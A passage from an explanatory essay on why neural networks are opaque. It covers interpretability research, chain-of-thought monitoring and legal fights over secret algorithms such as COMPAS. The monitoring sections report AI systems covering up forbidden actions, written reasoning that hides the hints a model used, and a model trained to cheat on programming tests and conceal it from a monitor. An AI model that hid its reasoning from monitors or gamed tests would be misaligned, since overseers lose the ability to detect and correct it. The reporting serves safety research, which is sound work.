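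Lindsey's main reasons are about urgency. AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also miss more as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors increasingly have to inspect the model's activations.

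The teams best placed to complete the full decomposition no longer treat it as their main job, even though they have the weights, the training records and plenty of computing power. This change is weak evidence about what is possible in principle, and Lindsey doesn't argue that nobody could ever complete the decomposition.

### Whether people can learn what a network knows

Even if researchers found all of a network's concepts, some might be so unlike human ones that no label would help people understand them. Chess is a good test of this because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and plays better than any person.

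Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that stood for ideas missing from human games. They kept only the ideas they could teach to another AI system, then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters without putting the ideas into words. Each player attempted puzzles that illustrated the ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better when they then attempted new puzzles of the same sort.

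Kim drew on theories of teaching, particularly the "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* summary of a book excerpt in *MIT Technology Review*, the players' comments suggested that they had grasped some of the reasons behind AlphaZero's moves, though it was hard to judge how completely.

The experiment does not show how well the method would work for others, because it had only four participants, all of them grandmasters, who are unusually good at learning chess. It is still evidence against the idea that a machine's concepts must be beyond human understanding. In Boge's terms, the players learned something about what AlphaZero had learned, but nothing about how its weights produce a move.

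The method may be harder to use in science, which has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon solve problems in ways that physicists can no longer follow. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he thinks that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage.

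## Experiments with networks designed to be readable

Engineers can try to build a network that people can read from the start, instead of decoding a finished one. If opacity comes from how people design networks, a different design should reduce it.

Two writers who blame design for the opacity of neural networks disagree about how easy it would be to make them readable. One of them, the sociologist David Beer, argues in The Conversation that the networks are opaque because of what their inventors wanted. They modelled their machines on the brain, which nobody understood, and hoped the machines would organise themselves. Beer writes that complexity and trade secrets also matter, but that researchers have pursued the unexplainable from the beginning.

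In 1956 the young mathematician Jack Cowan visited Wilfred Taylor in London and watched a learning machine that Taylor had spent several years building by hand. Cowan asked how it worked and concluded that Taylor "didn't really understand himself what was going on". David Rumelhart, who helped revive interest in neural networks in the 1980s, recalled spending hours tinkering with computer models without knowing why they worked or failed.

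These stories show that neural networks have been opaque from the start, but not that anyone wanted them to be. Beer also reads a lot into the term "hidden layers", which only means the layers between the input and the output. The XOR network has a hidden layer and is easy to understand. But Beer is right that the inventors wanted machines that adapt without instructions, and when a machine isn't given its rules, there is no written copy of them. He expects people to understand these systems even less in the future.

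### Data that comes in columns

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often use black boxes when they don't need them. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she disputed the common belief that a more accurate model has to be harder to understand. Her claim is strongest for structured data, where each column already means something, such as a person's age or number of missed payments. When such data is well prepared, she wrote, neural networks often do no better than much simpler models.

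One of her examples predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It answers yes for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, the model predicts no. These three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial risk score that ProPublica audited. A defendant can apply them in his head and see that his age and sex count against him.

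Rudin gives a general reason to expect such cases. Usually a great many models perform about equally well on a limited set of noisy data, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. A simple model is not guaranteed to exist, and finding it can take a lot of computation. But where one does exist, Kroll is right that using a more complex model is a choice.

She also distrusts the separate explanations that companies attach to black boxes. If an explanation always gave the same answer as the black box, people could use it instead. If it sometimes gives a different answer, it is wrong in those cases, and the people relying on it may not know which cases those are. This is a good objection to explanations that only imitate a model's outputs, but it doesn't apply to an account of the mechanism, like "the second neuron cancels the count", which anyone can check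 against the weights.

Photographs and text are harder, because a pixel means nothing by itself and no short rule about pixels will identify a bird. In 2019, Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built a network that compares patches of a new photograph with patches from its training photographs, then adds up the evidence from similarities, such as between two wings. On pictures of 200 bird species, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same kind of network without the comparisons. But an ordinary network still determines which patches count as similar, so people can read only the last step.

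### Retraining an old image network

Cammarata's evidence about image networks comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 network. Researchers used to think that people could make sense of only about 5 per cent of the neurons in its last layer, according to the Chinese press report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026). Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but kept its size and training images the same. He now considers 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

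He describes the changes as ordinary ones that engineers had adopted to help deep layers learn. 高 names ConvNeXt, a later image network, as an example of a modern design with such a readable last layer. InceptionV1 predates both batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range during training, and Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* had already suggested that poor training made the network's first features messy, probably because the gradient hardly reached them.

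Cammarata changed his tools as well as the network. Researchers often study a neuron in an image network by generating a picture that activates it as strongly as possible. His team now makes these pictures activate the network more like real photographs do, and also looks at what suppresses each neuron. Even the original InceptionV1 looks much more readable with the new tools, so they must account for part of the improvement. They can't account for all of it, because when he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy.

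Cammarata himself judged which neurons were "easily interpretable", in what he calls an informal research essay. He has put the network online, so other people can look at the neurons and disagree. A stricter test would be to ask someone to predict the activations from the descriptions alone, as Tigges and colleagues did for a language model.

He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In a small version, one neuron might respond to every kind of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for different kinds. In a harsher test on an early layer, Cammarata cut the number of neurons from 480 to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten responded to a broader but still coherent set of features, which is evidence against the idea that networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features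 together. One neuron detected curves and rings, replacing ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle.

This result counts against superposition in that layer, but the layer may be an easy case. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features shared space only when each one was usually absent. Curves and edges appear in almost every photograph, so the theory doesn't clearly predict that they would share space. Rare features, like the names of particular people in a language model, would be a better test.

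The retraining still counts against the view that making a network readable must make it perform worse, because engineers had adopted these improvements to make networks work better. Cammarata wrote that models that perform better tend to be easier to interpret.

### Networks with very few connections

Readable neurons only partly explain a network, because we also need to know how they work together. In an ordinary network, each neuron has thousands of connections, nearly all with nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models whose neurons have very few connections.

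After each training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in every table and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, until only about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers each. One task was to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well, freezing every other part of the network at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Deleting a task's circuit while leaving the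 rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on that task.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

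A more complicated circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one bracket or two. It needs two if the list is inside another list. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among forty give only 0.05, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also made the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting stray open brackets in a comment before the list.

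This is an explanation in the demanding sense, since it predicted mistakes that nobody had seen. But the work took about one researcher-day per circuit, and the team chose three tasks that looked simple. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the network, so someone might find the nine that matter without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing its task. In the harder tasks, some concepts were still spread across several neurons that also did other things.

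*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to individual weights, comparing sparse models with ordinary ones, including the small language model Pythia-70m. Many weights in the sparse models are zero and need no explanation. The paper finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, while far fewer can in the ordinary models.

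The sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. One reason is that graphics chips multiply full tables of numbers quickly but save little time when zeros are scattered through them. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping the sparse models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

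Using a sparse model as a translation of an ordinary one may take less compute. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building translations for narrow but important behaviour such as deception, which would take less compute than translating a whole model.

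### Reasoning in words or in numbers

Developers also choose where a language model does its intermediate reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They could instead do more of it in their activations, which people can't read directly.

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) why models currently have to write down intermediate results to solve hard problems. In a transformer, information moves from the early layers to the later ones. To send a result back to the early layers for more work, the model has to write it down and read it in again. If a problem takes 1,000 steps that have to happen in order, and each of a model's 100 layers can do one, the model has to go through its layers ten times and write something down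 between passes.

For hard enough problems, a model has to write out some of its reasoning. People can usually understand this reasoning because models learned to write from human language. On easier problems, a model may write out its reasoning only out of habit, and a monitor that relies on the habit can miss things. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on hard problems, the model may never write out the part a monitor needs.

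Written reasoning can also be misleading. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose right answer was always "A". The models then often chose A for a new question when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 39 per cent.

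A chain of thought is therefore closer to an extra set of outputs on Ashby's sealed box, and it doesn't explain the network that produced it. But these outputs go back in as inputs, so a researcher can change a written step and see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

This design choice became a subject of public debate in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", which sends information through the same layers more than once before the model writes anything. In the example above, running all 100 layers twice would halve the number of passes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

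OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so it would still have to write down much of its reasoning. According to Hashim, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. In the 2025 paper, Pachocki and his co-authors had asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models. Constantin notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that people can't monitor.

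Models may become harder to monitor even if nobody changes their architecture. Developers improve a language model partly by lowering its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. A LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), gathers more evidence for this link.

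The OpenAI team also found that a model can gain more control over what it writes in its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding good results, or through training on text from other models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had called the lack of such control reassuring, because a model that can't choose what to write there can't easily hide anything. Both measures are imperfect guides to how well monitoring works, but the team expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

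Other training can push the opposite way. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought makes its answer easier to predict. For each question, they sample several chains and compare

log(probability of the answer given its own chain) − log(average probability of that answer over all the chains)

If a one-word answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others, its average probability is 0.35 and the reward is about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after every chain, the reward is zero because the chain gives no information about the answer.

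The experiment used a version of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, that had been trained to write shorter chains of thought. Another model scored the chains from 0 to 4 for how complete and clear they were.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the length savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
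| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

The researchers also tested a harder case, a smaller model they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. At first, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4 per cent and raised false alarms in 3.9 per cent of honest cases. Training the model simply to write more raised the detection rate to only 3.9 per cent.

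This is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating. The reward also favours chains that predict the answer, which a made-up justification can do too. Anwar and colleagues report that the chains became more faithful as well as more predictive, which reduces this concern, but the reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

### What readability costs

The performance a developer has to give up depends partly on what she wants to understand. Cammarata wanted each neuron to have a clear function, and achieved this with changes that also improve networks. Gao and colleagues wanted to be able to follow every connection, which took at least a hundred times as much computing power. If that ratio held for a model that normally costs $100 million to train, the readable version would cost $10 billion or more.

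Some of that inefficiency may be temporary, since many neurons in the sparse models stopped activating during training, and better methods might prevent this. Gao and colleagues also found that making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to read. So a readable network can be capable, but it has to be much bigger than an ordinary network of the same ability.

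Rudin's results don't carry over to language models, because her simple models start with data columns that people have already named, while a language model has to form its own concepts from text. But she was writing about high-stakes decisions, and many of those use data with named columns. The fact that nobody knows how to build a readable chatbot doesn't justify a bank's use of an unreadable network to score loan applications.

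The experiments do not settle whether people can understand complex behaviour in the largest models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into categories, and the sparse circuits close brackets and quotation marks. Cammarata's audit suggests that most neurons in large language models are readable without any special design, but inneratom-ai found that the largest models use huge numbers of them at once. Gao and colleagues expect that, even in the best case, their method's circuits for complex behaviour would be so large that people might need AI systems to understand them. In the worst case, they write, capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

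If readable designs keep falling behind on difficult tasks, either engineers haven't found the right design or those tasks have no compact solution. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by training larger and larger sparse models on one difficult task and checking whether the circuits keep shrinking at the same level of performance. This is currently too expensive to do with models anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

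## Documented cases of opacity through secrecy and control

Engineers who can't make sense of a network can at least inspect it, but most people whom an automated system scores, ranks or rejects see only the result. A few have gone to court to find out more, and the court records show that a system can be easy to understand and still be a black box to the people it affects.

### Three forms of opacity

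In her 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*, Jenna Burrell described three forms of opacity. Companies and governments may keep a system secret to protect a product from competitors, to stop people from cheating it, or to avoid scrutiny. Most people can't read code, so a system may be opaque to them even if the owner publishes everything. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy. Scale and complexity can also make a system opaque, because a learning algorithm may weigh thousands of variables at once in ways that don't match how people reason.

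Publishing the files would end the secrecy, but a person who can't read code would still need an engineer to explain the system. If the system is too complex, the engineer wouldn't understand it either.

Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that opacity can be a property of the user as well as of the system. They also argue that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque "in principle", meaning that perhaps no human is in a position to understand them. One reason they give is that people may not yet know the mathematics behind a system, though that could change.

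### Secrecy as a strategy

The law professor Frank Pasquale was mainly interested in secrecy. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), he describes three ways that firms keep black boxes closed. Real secrecy is a barrier such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty not to tell, like the one that stops a bank employee from revealing a customer's balance. The third, obfuscation, is burying the facts once secrecy has failed, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. Pasquale does not mean the rewriting of programs, which is also called obfuscation.

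He compares the result to a one-way mirror, because companies know the details of people's daily lives while people know almost nothing about how companies use that knowledge. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and she will never learn exactly how the lender's supplier calculated it.

Pasquale distrusts claims that a system is unknowable by nature. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, said that markets were "unredeemably opaque" and that regulators could never get more than a glimpse of how markets work. If that were true, regulating them would have little point. Pasquale asks whether some financiers keep their business opaque to avoid regulation. He defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", so his book is about opacity that somebody could fix and can't be used to settle whether any other kind exists.

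In his view, disclosure rules don't always fix opacity. Financiers have responded to them with more complicated transactions, which can prevent understanding as effectively as secrecy does. He thinks regulators should limit complexity when it brings no substantial gain in efficiency. In 2015, he wrote that complexity mattered less than secrecy at technology companies. That was reasonable for the search rankings and credit scores he was describing, but complexity matters much more in large language models.

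Buccafusco et al. (2025) write that trade secrets were once an afterthought to patents and copyrights, but are now central to companies' plans because so much innovation takes the form of algorithms and AI. They accept that trade secret law encourages firms to invest in work they might otherwise not do, but also report a growing body of research on firms that use the law to hide harmful or discriminatory behaviour.

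### The score that Eric Loomis could not check

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether someone will commit another crime.

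The report showed the scores as three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be. The judge still mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

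Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the tool as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check the accuracy of a score without knowing how the company had produced it. His expert witness added that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

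The appeal failed. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis could see the scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, such as 12 for the number of times police had arrested him. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading. The court also noted that he and the judge had the same copy of the assessment.

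That last point is true, but it means the judge could not see how the system worked either. In Ashby's terms, both had a single line from the log of a sealed box, one set of inputs with its outputs, and neither could change the inputs to see how the outputs changed.

The right to correct an answer is also less useful when the weights are secret. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 on Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the answers on his form but couldn't show how much it mattered, because he didn't know the answer's weight.

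The Wisconsin court limited the use of the scores. Judges may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision, and every report that includes them must carry warnings, including that the company has kept the method secret, that nobody has tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) compared these statements to warning labels. A judge can learn from them that a score may be wrong, but not whether a particular score is too high or by how much.

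*SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a summary by Wisconsin's public defenders, reports that the developer of COMPAS had said he didn't design it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin* in 2017.

### What outsiders learned about COMPAS

COMPAS was a black box without being a neural network. Northpointe's guide for its users gives the form of the violence score, which is roughly

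score = −w1·(age) − w2·(age at first arrest) + w3·(history of violence) + w4·(problems with work and education) + w5·(history of breaking rules)

This is the same kind of weighted sum that a single neuron computes. The guide leaves out the values of the weights. If they had been in the file, Loomis's lawyer could have checked the score with a calculator. A footnote in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reports Cynthia Rudin's view that COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, and that its documentation gives no sign that it is too complex to understand. Kroll's argument that inscrutability comes from power fits this case well.

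Outsiders could still test the tool and gain what Kroll calls extensional understanding. In a 2010 study published by California's prison system, the general score met the conventional standard of 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 70 per cent of the time. The violence score fell below that standard.

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, carried out the best-known audit of COMPAS. Its reporters used public records to get the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, then checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years. COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 48 per cent of white defendants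 as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants.

Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant the same thing for both groups because black and white defendants with that score reoffended at about the same rate. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows how both sides could be right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 40 |
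| People rated high risk | 75 | 50 |
| Share of those rated high risk who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those rated low risk who reoffend | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those who don't reoffend but were rated high risk | 60% | 33% |

The ratings mean the same thing in both groups, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and others proved that an imperfect score can't be equal in all these respects when the groups reoffend at different rates. Publishing the weights would not have settled the part of the argument about what counts as fair.

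Publishing the formula would also have let anyone quickly check how the scores depended on age and race. ProPublica had calculated that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of similar age and criminal record. In 2020, Rudin and two colleagues tried to reconstruct the formula from the published data. They found that the scores did not change linearly with age, contrary to what the company had said and ProPublica's calculation had assumed. Once they accounted for this, they no longer needed race to explain the scores, beyond its links with age and criminal record.

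The secret COMPAS formula was about as accurate as Rudin's three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched it with a formula that used only a person's age and number of earlier convictions. Their formula was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for COMPAS, whose questionnaire covers 137 items. Strangers recruited online also did about as well when the researchers pooled their guesses.

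These results weaken the case for secrecy, because a court could have used a published rule and lost little or no accuracy. They don't show how COMPAS works, since two tools that are each right 65 per cent of the time could disagree about as many as 70 per cent of people if they were never wrong about the same person.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

An Austrian case about a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month led to a much stronger ruling than Loomis's challenge to his prison sentence. The phone company refused to give the contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

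European data protection law gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give this information to CK, a woman the company had scored. The company claimed a trade secret and said it had already told her enough. It had told her that certain data about her had been "given equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand the score, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, decided that the company had complied.

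CK sued the city, and a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which people got the same value. To let her check that this information was true, the company would also have to provide scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

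The judges had reason to want a check, because the information CK received showed her credit standing as very good, yet the actual assessment had led the phone company to turn her down. An owner that keeps its method secret can give a false explanation, and the recipient may have no way to tell.

The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which answered in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard.

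The court distinguished disclosure from explanation, much as a list of weights differs from a statement like "the second neuron cancels the count". In Burrell's terms, the judges saw that ending the secrecy would still leave CK facing opacity from technical illiteracy, and they made the company responsible for that too.

Companies can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data. But *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the ruling, explains that they must then give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the court held that European law does not allow such a blanket rule.

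The judges who decided the Wisconsin appeal had not seen the formula either, whereas the European procedure lets someone independent read such a formula even if the customer never does.

The press release also suggests telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. This is useful to her, but the company can work it out by rerunning the system with a different address history, which it could also do with a neural network that nobody understands. The counting and comparing versions of the XOR network would yield exactly the same statements of this kind.

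Describing the "procedure and principles actually applied" may require more. The expert's list assumed a formula with a separate value for each factor, which Dun & Bradstreet's staff could presumably read. A lender using a large neural network could give a regulator every weight and still be unable to write the explanation, for reasons other than secrecy.

An explanation of one decision also can't reveal a pattern like the one in Broward County, which appears only when someone compares thousands of people. This is partly why Kroll rejects an individual right to explanation as a cure for opacity. ProPublica needed the records to find the pattern, but not an explanation from Northpointe.

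### What AI developers disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere have measured the secrecy of AI companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model such as the ones behind chatbots. The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each "yes". The questions include whether the company discloses where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how people use the finished model.

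The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The researchers had changed many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't mean that the same companies became that much more secretive on the same points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

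The index measures what companies disclose, and a company can disclose everything it knows without knowing how its model works. IBM, for example, is open about its data and computing power, but that information doesn't show what the neurons in its Granite models do together.

Some developers now give a few outsiders much more access than they give the public. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun working with access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. The team can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, according to the Japanese press report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

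Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that METR decides what to conclude and can publish it without Anthropic's approval. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some of the information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

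The arrangement had its first major test three weeks later, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

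The public therefore has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. It is better off than Loomis was, because METR has a right to disclose that Anthropic made cuts and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cuts on this scale are not inevitable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of the risks from AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

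OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. At least one of the four, Cammarata's employer Goodfire, specialises in studying the inside of networks.

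People with access also need the skills to use it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well, according to EconoTimes.

| Who is looking | What they can examine | What may be withheld, and by whom |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Loomis | His answers and three scores | The weights and the method, by Northpointe |
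| CK, after the European ruling | An explanation of which data the company used and how | Trade secrets, if a regulator or court agrees |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee can | Sensitive passages in published reports, by Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Confidential passages in published reports, by OpenAI |
| Anyone who downloads published weights | Every weight and activation | Often the training data, by the developer |

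Anthropic hopes to close the gap between what evaluators such as METR understand about its systems and what it understands. But even if an access agreement closed this gap completely, METR would understand the models only as well as Anthropic's staff do, and by Amodei's account the company doesn't understand them.

### When the weights are public

Court files and access agreements are good evidence of who is kept from knowing what, and on whose authority, but not of whether anyone could know it. The Wisconsin court decided that Loomis could be sentenced without seeing the formula, and it didn't have to consider whether an expert could have understood it. METR's contract determines what its staff may read and publish, but it would look much the same whether Claude's workings were simple or too complex for anyone to understand.

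Anyone can download versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, run them and change any weight. Researchers have labelled many neurons in these models and traced some circuits, but they have not explained any of the models as a whole. Secrecy about the weights is therefore not the only cause of opacity.

A sceptic could argue that developers who publish their models' weights are still hiding something. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all publish weights, yet they scored far below IBM on the transparency index. Perhaps a researcher who knew exactly what text a model had learned from could work out what its neurons do.

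A few models are more open than that. For its Pythia models, the nonprofit EleutherAI published the training text, the code, the order in which the models saw the examples and 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. Researchers can use these to study how a neuron got its function. Even so, the weights of ordinary models, including Pythia-70m, proved much harder to explain than those of sparse models. ARC's 432-weight network is an even clearer case, because ARC trained it and published the weights but still can't fully explain it.

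Something other than secrecy causes the opacity that remains in these cases. It could be complexity that no design would have avoided, or a poor choice of design, since the sparse networks were easier to read. Or too few people may have worked on the problem for long enough.

Tigges and colleagues studied an open model, so inneratom-ai could check their figures independently. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Claude without Anthropic's permission. Keeping a network's weights private reduces the number of people who can try to understand it, though it doesn't make the network more complex.
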